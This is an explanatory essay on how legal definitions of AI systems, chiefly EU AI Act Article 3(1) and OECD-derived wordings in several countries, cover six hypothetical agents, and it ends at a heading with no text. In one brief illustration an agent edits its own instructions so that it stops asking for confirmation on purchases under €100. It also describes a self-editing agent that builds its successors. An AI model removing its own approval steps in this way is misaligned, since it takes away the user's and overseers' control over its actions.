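# How statutory definitions of AI systems decide which goal-directed agents fall under oversight

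## What a legal definition does, and six systems to test it on

A statutory definition sets what a term means within a particular law. In laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the term is usually "artificial intelligence" or "AI system", and its definition determines which software the law can cover. The first such definition in American federal law dates from 2018. Since then, companies have begun to sell AI agents, which take in information, choose steps towards a goal and carry them out with little human involvement between steps, usually through tools such as a web browser or a payment service. An agent can spend money, send messages and change records before anyone checks what it has done. Whether a given law covers it depends on a few words in the definition, which legislators often chose before such products existed.

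A definition of AI sets only part of a law's scope. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates what a law regulates from whom it binds, where it applies and when it takes effect, and the definition deals with the first of these. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation, given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. The same wording can have both faults. Schuett points out that defining AI as systems able to achieve goals in the world would cover programs that play games but exclude a driverless car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because it fails at its goal. Since both faults depend on the law's aim, wording that is far too broad for a licensing law may be fine for a law that only requires an agency to count its AI projects. Schuett recommended setting the scope by naming the risky techniques, uses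 and capabilities instead of using the term "AI", but the EU's legislators kept the term.

Meeting a definition does not by itself create a duty. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the EU's AI Act but do not bind the courts, give an e-mail spam filter as an example of an AI system, provided it learned from messages that people had labelled. But the Act attaches duties to AI systems only if they also fall into one of three categories: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, and a short list of systems with transparency rules. An ordinary spam filter fits none of them, so its maker has no duties under the Act, and the Commission expects the same for the "vast majority" of AI systems. Software that does not meet the definition cannot fall into any of these categories, however much harm it does, so anyone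 who wants it supervised has to find another law.

### Where the wording comes from

American drafters usually borrow their definitions of AI from earlier texts. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the Aspen Institute's programme Aspen Digital, traces nearly all definitions of AI in existing and proposed law to four families. The first comes from the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, a defence law that offers five alternative descriptions, including systems that learn from data, systems designed to think like a human and systems designed to act rationally. The second began with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and describes a machine that works from inputs and objectives to outputs. The third, "automated decision system", comes from the Algorithmic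 Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that Congress never passed, and covers almost any computation that makes or supports a decision affecting consumers. The fourth and newest, general-purpose AI, comes from the EU's AI Act and concerns models that other companies can build into many products. The handbook draws on interviews with legislative staff and reports that drafters reuse these wordings whole, lightly altered or mixed together, even in laws with very different goals.

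*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared the texts of 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 and also found copying. Some bills closely followed model bills, though the study measured shared language in general and not definitions alone. A copied definition can become over-inclusive, even with its wording unchanged, if the new law has a different purpose. The breadth of the defence definition helped the Pentagon coordinate its projects and justify its budgets. In a regulatory law, the same breadth may take in conventional automation, which is why the handbook's entry on the defence act calls the borrowing "problematic". Adams and colleagues observe that companion terms such as "deployer", "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" often decide who is covered and when obligations begin, so a drafter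 who borrows the definition alone loses any narrowing those terms provided.

### Agents, goals and self-modification

"Agent" is an even looser term than "AI". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) describes a "hodgepodge of definitions" across research disciplines and predicts problems for policy. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* gives a minimal definition, under which an agent takes in input from its environment, processes it, and then executes actions that may affect that environment. The Commission does not treat agents as a separate category under the Act, because it considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. However, it says only that an agent will "typically" be an AI system. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*,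 reported a warning from the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the definition may not capture what agents do autonomously.

Agents are useful because people can let them choose how to reach a goal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination, and the service would be unworkable if passengers had to specify every turn and every touch of the brake. A system is goal-directed, in the sense needed here, if the pursuit of some outcome best explains its behaviour. Nobody needs to have written that outcome down, and the system does not need to want anything. A chess program that learned only by playing may contain no code about strategy, yet an opponent can best predict its next move by looking for the move that wins.

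Most products now sold as agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. On its own, the model takes in text, puts out text and stops. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, describes what developers add. The model receives the user's request together with descriptions of the available tools. It produces a plan and then a call to one of the tools, such as a flight search or an e-mail to send, in a format that ordinary software can execute. The surrounding program makes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The developer can make some calls wait for the user's approval.

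Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this loop makes a program an agent, whatever the size of the model. On their account, a very large model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one that runs in a loop with permission to alter a database has a great deal. They also object to the common view of autonomy as a sliding scale, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) adopts. The two views seem compatible, because a program either runs in a loop or does not, but how many turns it takes before a person must approve something, and which tools it may use, are matters of degree.

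Some agents can also change themselves, and it matters which part changes. A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets and that hold what the model has learned. In most products they stay fixed during use. Changing them takes more training, which needs data or rewards and a good deal of computing, and nobody can read the result line by line. An agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions the model reads at the start of a task, the memory of earlier sessions that the program feeds back to it, and the code that runs the loop and grants access to tools. These are all outside the parameters, and changing any of them can be as simple as editing a file. For example, if an agent with permission to edit its own instructions adds the line "do not ask for confirmation below €100", it can start making purchases below that amount without asking, even though its parameters have not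 changed.

A self-modifying system is one that alters any of the four while in use. The mildest form is already common. Darous notes that ChatGPT has had a memory feature since February 2024. A statute that refers to learning clearly covers a system that retrains itself, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that rewrites its own instructions.

### How the OECD sorts definitions of agents

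The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026), by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, is the fullest attempt to compare agents with a legal definition. It checks existing definitions of agents against each element of the OECD's own definition of an AI system, on which the EU modelled its wording. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources reviewed include objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Autonomy is also prevalent, while influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference are frequent but not universal. Data and input appear in only 4 of the 18.

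Inference is the awkward element. A system infers when it works out from its input how to produce its output, instead of executing rules that people wrote in full. Inference is central to the OECD and EU definitions, but definitions of agents often leave it implicit, presumably because they were written with language models in mind and inference was taken for granted. A program could therefore match the usual description of an agent in every other respect, and lawyers could still disagree about whether it infers anything.

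The paper also distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over longer periods with minimal supervision. Osmond and Jego criticise the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, for making almost the same distinction, because they think a single agent with tools already carries the distinctive risk. Their criticism seems right as a point about law, but it applies less to the OECD paper, which reports how people use the terms and sets no threshold for regulation.

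Autonomy and agency also differ. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper reserves "agency" for the capacity to formulate goals, reason over the long term and adapt strategy. A thermostat acts without supervision but has none of these abilities. The paper sets out four levels of autonomy of action, which a travel-booking program can illustrate. At the lowest level, the program recommends a flight and only the traveller can book it. At the second, it proposes a booking and waits for approval. At the third, it books unless the traveller steps in, and at the highest, it books with no human involvement. The same software could run at any of the four levels, depending on a setting.

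### The six test systems

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel characterise AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and the six imaginary systems below differ on all four. They also differ in who worked out the steps they follow, what can change after release, and whether they are sold.

The script handles refunds for an online shop. If a claim arrives within 30 days and the item cost less than €50, the script pays the refund; otherwise it passes the claim to an employee. A programmer wrote every rule, and the same claim always gets the same answer. The script runs all night without supervision, so it is autonomous in the everyday sense, but explaining what it does requires no mention of a goal.

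The planner finds routes for a delivery company. A dispatcher enters a destination, and the program searches a road map, with tolls and fuel costs, for the cheapest route. It has learned nothing from data. People wrote the search procedure and stated the goal explicitly, but nobody wrote the route it returns, and that route may well surprise the dispatcher.

The controller divides a satellite's bandwidth among regions as demand shifts. Engineers built it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour those that scored well. They chose the reward, which is the share of customers' demand that the satellite meets, and training produced the allocation policy. The controller's parameters stay fixed once it is in service. The setting comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which place a satellite network that predicts traffic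 by machine learning outside the AI Act's definition.

The assistant agent is the first of the six systems to use a language model. A travel company builds it on a model that another firm trained, and sells it to the public. A customer types "Lisbon by Thursday evening, under €400", and the agent searches, compares options, fills in forms and pays with a stored card. Its parameters are fixed and it keeps no notes between trips, so its behaviour varies only with the request and what its tools return.

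The company that made the self-editing agent uses it only internally, for research on AI. The agent rewrites its own instructions and the code that runs it, keeps the changes that improve its test results, and sets up the training runs that produce its successors. It changes more than the other five systems do. It is also the only one that no customer buys or uses, which matters under any law that begins to apply when a product reaches the market.

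The agent team does a manufacturer's purchasing. The manufacturer's own agent receives an order for parts and delegates the work to agents from three different providers. One looks for suppliers, one negotiates the price, and one makes the payment. Each can pass work on to further agents, and no person decided in advance how to split the job. If the money goes to the wrong supplier, every provider may be able to show that its own agent worked as designed, and no company offered the combination as a product.

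## Definitions by inference: the OECD wording and the EU AI Act

Whether the EU's AI Act covers any of the six test systems depends first on Article 3(1), which closely follows the OECD's definition. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system's design must allow for "varying levels of autonomy", and its outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may adapt after release but need not.

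In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission divides the AI Act's definition into seven elements. It says that a system need not show all of them all the time, and that an element may appear only in the building phase, before release, or only in the use phase, after it.

### Elements that almost any software meets

The term "machine-based" excludes almost nothing. It covers hardware and software together, and the Commission extends it to quantum computers and to biological systems that can compute.

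A system can be autonomous under the Act without working unattended for any length of time. Recital 12, part of the preamble that explains the Act's articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". In the European Commission's example, a person enters every input by hand and the system then produces the output by itself. The Commission counts this as enough independence because nobody controlled the output manually or specified it exactly. Only systems designed to work solely under full manual control fail this test, so even a pocket calculator seems to pass. All four of the OECD's levels of autonomy of action also pass, including the lowest, at which a program only makes recommendations.

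The autonomy condition may never determine whether a system meets the definition. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", since the capacity to generate outputs makes a system independent. If so, any system that infers is autonomous enough to meet the condition, whether it is an agent that spends money unattended or a program that waits for approval at every step. The degree of autonomy matters later, when the provider of a high-risk system plans how people will oversee it.

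The list of outputs does not include actions, the usual output in definitions of agents. This gap is smaller than it looks because "such as" leaves the list open, although the Commission writes as though every output belonged to one of the four named categories. The Commission also says that a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically. A program that suggests a flight makes a recommendation, but if it then pays for the flight, it has made a decision. A language model acts through tool calls, which are text, so they probably count as content even before other software executes them.

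Influence on an environment is just as easy to show. The environment can be physical, like the objects a robot arm moves, or virtual, like a database. The Commission concludes from this element that AI systems "are not passive", but the Act requires only outputs that *can* have an influence. A chatbot's answer can influence an environment if somebody acts on it.

### What "infers how" means

The remaining condition is inference, which the European Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Recital 12 contrasts systems that infer with software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons". But the recital uses "infer" for two processes, which happen at different points in a system's lifecycle.

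Inference can mean producing an output from an input, as a spam filter does in use when it classifies a message. It can also mean deriving a model or an algorithm from data, which happened during the filter's development, when training determined which features make a message suspicious.

Article 3(1) uses the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" rather than the simpler "infers outputs", which suggests that it refers to the building phase. The OECD's *What is AI?*, which summarises the official memorandum on the OECD definition, explains the phrase as "also referring to the build phase". One paragraph of the Commission's guidelines omits the "also" and so ties the phrase to the building phase alone, but the surrounding paragraphs keep both meanings. The wider reading is probably intended, since the recital lists both.

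The distinction matters for agents because most of them have fixed parameters. If inference meant deriving a model during use, the assistant agent would fall outside the definition, since it learns nothing from one trip to the next. A lawyer for the travel company could argue that the system inferred how to generate outputs only during training, that training ended before the product existed, and that the product now only runs the same arithmetic on new numbers, as a spreadsheet does. This argument fails under the building-phase reading, because learning from data is one of the techniques that recital 12 names and the learning can take place before release. Otherwise, nearly every commercial product based on machine learning, including the spam filter, would fall outside the definition as soon as its training stopped.

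The travel company could also object that its own system never derived a model in any phase, because the company trained nothing and only wrote a program around a finished model it had bought access to. The building-phase reading answers this objection less well. The use-phase meaning helps, because the assistant agent works out from each request which searches to run and in what order, and no person wrote that sequence. The words "infers how" arguably suit an agent in use better than a spam filter, because the agent has to find a procedure as well as an answer.

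The use-phase meaning alone, however, is too broad to separate AI from other software. The refund script also gets an output from an input, and it differs from an AI system only in how its programmer built it.

A system can qualify without learning from data. Recital 12 also covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which people encode facts and rules and the system draws conclusions from them. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which reasons from symptoms using knowledge that doctors supplied. The OECD discusses the chess computer Deep Blue. Its engineers gave it the rules of the game, which allowed it to play legal moves, and its good moves came largely from its ability to reason about how a game might continue. A program can therefore be an AI system even if people wrote down all the knowledge it uses, provided that it combines this knowledge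 into answers they did not write. The limit is hard to place, partly because the Commission's guidelines exclude a chess program that appears to work much as Deep Blue did.

### The argument for covering agents

The European Commission argues in its online answer about agents that an agent is typically an AI system. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and usually have some form of interface, which recital 97 treats as a component of a system. A model with an interface is a system, so the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models typically both apply.

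In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a guide for companies that build agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that an agent "satisfies every element" of the definition in Article 3(1). They apply the clause on varying autonomy to all agents, from those that need confirmation for each action to those that need none. They apply the clause on adaptiveness to memory and adjustment after feedback, and the clause on environments to tools that change something outside the model, such as a customer's records. They think the legislators deliberately gave agents no category of their own, because a definition based on function would not need rewriting each time developers adopted a new architecture.

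Their conclusion seems right for agents built on language models, but the argument has gaps. They discuss the clauses that suit agents best and say little about inference, the only clause that excludes much. They also define an agent as an AI system with further abilities, such as planning and calling tools, so their agents meet the definition of an AI system by assumption. That does little harm in a guide for companies that already know they are using a language model, but it doesn't help decide whether the definition covers a program sold as an "agent" when a programmer wrote every branch it can take. They also claim too much in saying that the clause on environments captures exactly what distinguishes agents from models that merely produce text, since every AI system, including a chatbot, has to meet that clause.

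The history of the wording is better evidence that the definition covers agents. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and traced most official definitions to a few sources. The chain begins with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which is organised around agents that perceive an environment and act on it. An OECD expert group adopted the textbook's approach in 2019. It treated "AI system" and "intelligent agent" as the same thing, and Sun and colleagues find its definition almost identical to the textbook's definition of an agent. The definition therefore began as a description of agents, and lawyers do not have to stretch it to cover them, although the people who wrote it were not thinking of language models.

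The same history helps explain the low bar for autonomy. The OECD group divided a system into sensors, a logic and actuators, and allowed people to serve as the sensors or actuators. A program that scored loan applications could therefore count as an AI system even if bank staff made the final decision. According to Sun and colleagues, later documents often described such cases as AI with a low level of autonomy.

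The Commission's conclusion that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents" does not follow from a statement about what agents typically are. Such a statement supports only the narrower conclusion that most agents need no category of their own. The Commission explains that it could hardly be more precise than "typically", because the Act does not define "agent".

The argument also requires a general-purpose model inside the agent, and the controller has none. The controller fits the Commission's minimal description of an agent, but it cannot qualify as an AI system on the basis of a model combined with an interface. Someone would have to show directly that it infers, and the guidelines' exclusion of certain optimisation systems is an obstacle to that. A similar problem arises for the planner, which searches a map without a language model. Legal status is therefore least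 certain for the older kinds of agent, which have been in use for decades.

The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". Nannini and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which implements the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while running. A later change of view would probably matter most for systems like the controller, because it would be hard to exclude agents built on language models without also excluding chatbots, which the Act's transparency rules plainly treat as AI systems.

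### Three test systems under Article 3(1)

The script meets most of the definition. It is software running on a machine. It passes the test for autonomy because it decides customers' claims without anyone controlling the result. Its output is a decision that moves money. It fails only on inference, because a programmer wrote both conditions and both outcomes, and the script never combines them into anything new.

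The refund code would meet the definition if the shop added a third condition, a fraud score from a model trained on past transactions. The rules would then no longer be defined "solely" by people, and the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions among its examples of AI systems. The change would add only a few lines to the code, and the customer would notice no difference.

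The assistant agent meets every element of the definition. Its model learned from text, and the European Commission cites language models that learn to predict the next piece of a sentence as an example of machine learning. From a request for a trip to Lisbon, the agent produces a comparison of flights, several completed forms and a purchase. These outputs change the airline's records and the customer's bank balance. The agent would still meet the definition if it had to stop for approval before paying. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act regulates both the general-purpose model and the agent built on it. The firm that trained the model is responsible for it, and the travel company is responsible for the agent.

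Meeting the definition brings the travel company few duties. Its agent is subject to the ban on harmful manipulation and, since 2 August 2026, to the transparency rules for systems intended to interact with people. Booking holidays is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents shows how much the requirements depend on an agent's job. An agent that answers customers and pays refunds mainly has to satisfy the transparency rules. An agent that screens job applications can run the same model in the same loop, but it is high-risk and will face the full set of requirements from December 2027.

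For the agent team, it is hard to decide what counts as one system. Each of its four agents is an AI system for the same reasons as the assistant agent. The team as a whole also seems to meet every element, since it turns an order into a purchase through steps that no person wrote. But Article 3(1) contains no rule for where one system ends and another begins. Sun and colleagues propose defining a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. That definition would help separate a model from the system around it, but it would not settle how many systems the team is, because the team has several models and interfaces and fits the description as one system or as four.

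Article 3(1) refers to a system "designed" to operate with some autonomy, which may count against treating the team as a single system. Nobody designed this division of labour, although the manufacturer did choose to let its own agent delegate. The Commission does not resolve the point in its answer on agents, where it notes only that the relation between the terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" is still evolving.

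If the team counts as four systems, each provider is responsible for its own agent, and nobody is responsible for how the agents interact. If it counts as one system, it needs a provider, and the obvious candidate is the manufacturer that put the combined agents into use. The distinction makes little difference in ordinary purchasing, which is not a high-risk use. It would matter a good deal in recruitment, if one company's agent found candidates, another's ranked them and a third's wrote the rejections.

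### The same wording in other laws

Versions of this definition now appear in laws and standards well beyond the EU. Sun and colleagues also find that the OECD and the EU influenced each other. The OECD revised its definition in 2023 partly to keep it in line with the Act, which was still a draft, and the final Act moved closer to the revised text. Because the two OECD versions differ, a later law's wording can show which one it copied. According to the OECD, the older text described systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set" of objectives and influence "real" environments. The revised text added inference and "content", replaced "real" with "physical" and dropped the requirement that people define the objectives.

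The closest copy is in the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the treaty as covering outputs that "may influence" an environment, where the Act uses "can influence". Like the OECD definition, the treaty does not require autonomy. Neither difference changes whether a test system is covered, because the Act's autonomy condition excludes so little.

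The treaty is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three of the Council's member states. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the three required member-state ratifications are still missing. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty's own definition may never matter much for a business in the EU.

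Brazil's pending Bill 2338/2023 defines AI systems on the OECD pattern, so it should give the same results as the EU AI Act if that definition survives. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Chamber's committee immediately reopened the question by including the definition in the first topic for its hearings in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). According to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), the bill was still waiting for the Chamber on 26 May 2026, and the government had by then proposed a companion bill to create a national system for regulating AI.

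California adopted a version in Assembly Bill 2885, which the legislature passed in 2024 to give several state laws one definition of AI. The definition, in effect since January 2025, covers an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer how to generate outputs, so it still includes the assistant agent and excludes the script. The word "engineered" comes from ISO's definition. NIST, the American standards institute, had earlier drawn on texts from both ISO, the international standards body, and the OECD for its own definition. California also leaves out the list of outputs, so it doesn't matter whether a payment counts as a decision.

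South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its definition mixes the two OECD versions. In the translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system "infers results" for "a given objective" and affects the "real and virtual environment". "Infers" matches the revised OECD text, while "given", "real" and the absence of "content" match the older one. "Infers results" most naturally means producing outputs in use, which the assistant agent does.

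The script is less clearly outside the Korean definition than the European one. The Basic Act requires an "AI-based" system, and it defines AI as the electronic implementation of human abilities such as reasoning and judgment. An official could argue that deciding on refunds takes judgment, and that the script implements it electronically. The definition has no counterpart to the EU's recital on rules written solely by people. Still, the argument is not strong, because the word "infers" has to exclude something. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, recommends limiting the definition to systems that infer by machine learning, using "parameters unknown to the provider or user". That would exclude the script and the planner but keep the assistant agent.

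The Korean wording may soon change. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reported in September that a working group had begun drafting amendments and that AI agents were among its topics. In November, Korea's national AI strategy committee decided that the government should revise the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Any Korean rule on agents would then probably rest on the Basic Act's definition.

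Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, contains the one difference that could change whether a system counts as an AI system. Its definition of AI is nearly the same as South Korea's, but in the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an AI system must also "have self-adaptation ability after deployment". Under the EU's Act, a system only "may" adapt. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Terms in the 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence*, which prints the Vietnamese beside the English, has "capable of self-adaptation", and the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the clause the same way, so the difference is not one translator's error.

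Read literally, Vietnam's law does not cover the assistant agent, because the agent has fixed parameters and keeps no notes between trips. A Vietnamese authority would more likely take the phrase as a description of what AI systems in general can do, because the literal reading would weaken Article 11. That article requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated sound, images and video. Most systems that hold conversations or generate images have fixed parameters in use, and many would escape those duties. Still, Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) warns that the law has many vague points that the government has yet to clarify. A company that wants to keep such an agent outside the law has an argument in Vietnam that it would not have in the EU.

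## Definitions by technique, and the EU's exclusion of simple optimisation

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software "developed with one or more of the techniques" in Annex I and able to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The definition did not mention inference. Annex I listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, including reinforcement learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and deductive engines; and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

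This kind of definition depends on how engineers built the software, which a company can usually establish from its own records. According to Clifford Chance's *The future of AI regulation in Europe and its global impact* (2021), the Commission wanted wording precise enough for legal certainty but flexible enough to last, so the proposal allowed it to update the list as technology changed. The Commission also wanted the definition to be technology-neutral, which is hard to achieve with a list of technologies, and the list came close only because it was very long. Its third group covers much ordinary business software. Legal AIR's *AI according to the European Commission* gives the example of scheduling delivery networks, which closely matches the planner.

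### Canada's list and its human data

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill called C-27. The law firm AHBL quotes the definition. An AI system "processes data related to human activities" through "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique", and its output may be content, a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. It must also do so at least partly autonomously. (A genetic algorithm tries many candidate solutions, recombines the best ones and repeats.)

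Read literally, the words "or another technique" cover any method, including the two conditions in the refund script, so the list has almost no effect. A court could avoid that result by reading them as "another technique of the same kind", a common approach to general words at the end of a list. That reading would exclude the script, because the three named techniques all produce solutions that no programmer wrote and the script does not.

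The phrase about data has the opposite effect, because it can exclude very capable systems. An agent that runs a chemistry laboratory, choosing each experiment from the results of the last and directing robot arms to mix the reagents, may use a neural network and work for days without supervision, but its data concern molecules rather than human activities. The self-editing agent similarly works mainly on code and test scores. An official could argue that its data qualify because people wrote the original code and AI research is a human activity, but by that reasoning almost all data would qualify and the phrase would exclude almost nothing.

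| Test system | EU proposal, 2021 | Canadian bill, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Unclear; two rules might pass for a tiny expert system | Yes, if "another technique" means any technique |
| Planner | Yes, by search and optimisation | Probably; deliveries are a human activity |
| Controller | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Probably; it responds to customers' demand |
| Assistant agent | Yes, by machine learning | Yes |
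| Self-editing agent | Yes, by machine learning | Doubtful, because of its data |
| Agent team | Yes, at least for each agent | Yes |

The bill's aim helps explain the restriction. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the department responsible, described the right to equality and freedom from discrimination as the "cornerstone" of the act. A system can't discriminate between people without processing information about them, directly or indirectly. The phrase therefore suits a law against biased decisions but fits poorly in one about what an autonomous agent might do to a laboratory or a power grid.

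The government gave up both restrictions in November 2023. The department said its new definition would be "agnostic to specific techniques or data" and would use inference to separate AI from other computation. It said that there had been no international consensus on the key concepts when the bill was introduced, and that businesses had since complained about the cost of working with different definitions in different countries. In DWW's *Proposed amendments to AIDA* (2023), which marks the changes on the original text, an AI system is one that "using a model, makes inferences" to generate output. That wording would have covered the laboratory agent and the self-editing agent. It never became law, because the bill was still in committee when the session ended on 6 January 2025, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022). A later privacy bill, Parliament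 of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, has reached second reading, and there is no AI act in its title.

### Why the EU dropped its list

The EU's list drew objections within months, mostly about its breadth. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might still leave loopholes. In member states' comments to the Council of the EU's working party (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021), the Netherlands argued that the definition, the "extensive list of techniques" and the list of high-risk uses were all broad and made each other worse. It said the combination could subject algorithms that posed minimal risk to anybody's rights to regulation, and that the cost would fall hardest on small companies.

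The Commission's power to update the list was also open to legal challenge. Slovakia asked for a legal opinion on how far the EU treaties allowed such powers. The Netherlands called the annexes "essential elements" of the law, which the treaties reserve for the legislature.

Civil-society groups defended the broad definition. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch argued in a joint statement, *EU policy makers* (2021), that a system's impact on people matters, not the technology behind it. Public authorities and companies already used fairly simple software to manage welfare payments and score people's creditworthiness. A narrow definition would exclude such software and reward companies for choosing simpler methods over newer ones. According to LSTS, Mireille Hildebrandt's research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, she considered the Council's plan to exclude "classic" software a grave mistake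 because many systems that make decisions about people clearly fall within the logic- and knowledge-based group.

The incentive argument is weaker than it looks, because a law that nudged companies towards simple formulas might do some good. People can inspect these more easily than neural networks. The argument about impact is much stronger, because a crude rule that wrongly stops welfare payments harms the people who depend on them just as much as a sophisticated one does.

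In November 2022 the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and deleted Annex I along with the Commission's power to amend it. BusinessEurope (2022), an employers' federation, commended the decision. But the Council's new recitals put back most of Annex I's third group of techniques. One recital counted logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and "search and optimisation methods" as machine learning, and the next also listed search and optimisation as a logic-based approach, so the planner could qualify under either heading.

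*The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) follows the dispute through the EU's institutions. Sun and colleagues summarise it as a contest between a "broad" definition, which covers any AI technique as well as other software, and a "narrow" one limited to specific techniques. The final Act avoided choosing between them. Article 3(1) names no technique, and under recital 12 the techniques that enable inference "include" machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding in themselves, and "include" leaves room for methods not yet invented.

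CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, uses the rise of agents to defend this neutrality. It argues that legislators cannot update the framework for every technical development and that a separate legal category for "agentic AI" is unnecessary. That may be right, but agents are a poor example of the problem with the list in Annex I, which was how it handled old software. The list would have covered every agent built on a language model without any update, because all of them use machine learning.

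### The four exclusions

Once the list had gone, the European Commission had to explain in guidelines where AI ends and ordinary software begins, and it consulted the public first. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), written for the Commission by a Brussels think tank, found that a major worry was that traditional software would be included by accident. CEPS also warned that the respondents were unrepresentative. Industry organisations, AI providers and deployers made up 47.2% of them, and citizens 5.74%.

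The guidelines address that worry with four exclusions. According to the European Commission, some systems that can infer "in a narrow manner" may still fall outside the definition because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

Basic data processing is the least controversial of the four. It follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The refund script falls into this category, as do a database query that lists everyone who bought a product last month and a dashboard that shows average sales by region.

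Simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, learn only a little from data. The Commission concedes that they "technically may be classified" as machine learning but excludes them "due to [their] performance", which a basic statistical rule could match.

The exclusion for mathematical optimisation covers software that helps other software find the best value of some measure, such as the lowest cost. An exact calculation can be slow, so engineers may train a model to approximate part of it. In weather forecasting, for example, a learned model can estimate what happens inside clouds and pass the result to an established physics model. The Commission accepts that such systems can infer but says that they "do not transcend 'basic data processing'", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. It says that if they adjust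 themselves, they do so to improve "computational performance" and not to permit "adjustments of their decision making models in an intelligent way". An excluded system can apparently change how quickly it reaches an answer, but not how it decides what the answer is. The guidelines never define "intelligent", so this test for artificial intelligence is partly circular.

The last exclusion covers classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough solution when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax. The program searches through its legal moves, the possible replies, and so on to a fixed depth, then scores the resulting positions, perhaps by counting the pieces left on each side. It selects its move on the assumption that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Looking one move and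 one reply ahead, it chooses the move $m$ that maximises $\min_r v(m,r)$, where $v(m,r)$ is the score after move $m$ and reply $r$. If one move leads to a score of 5 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to 1 or 0, the program plays the second because its lowest possible score is 0 rather than −3.

### Where the guidelines contradict themselves

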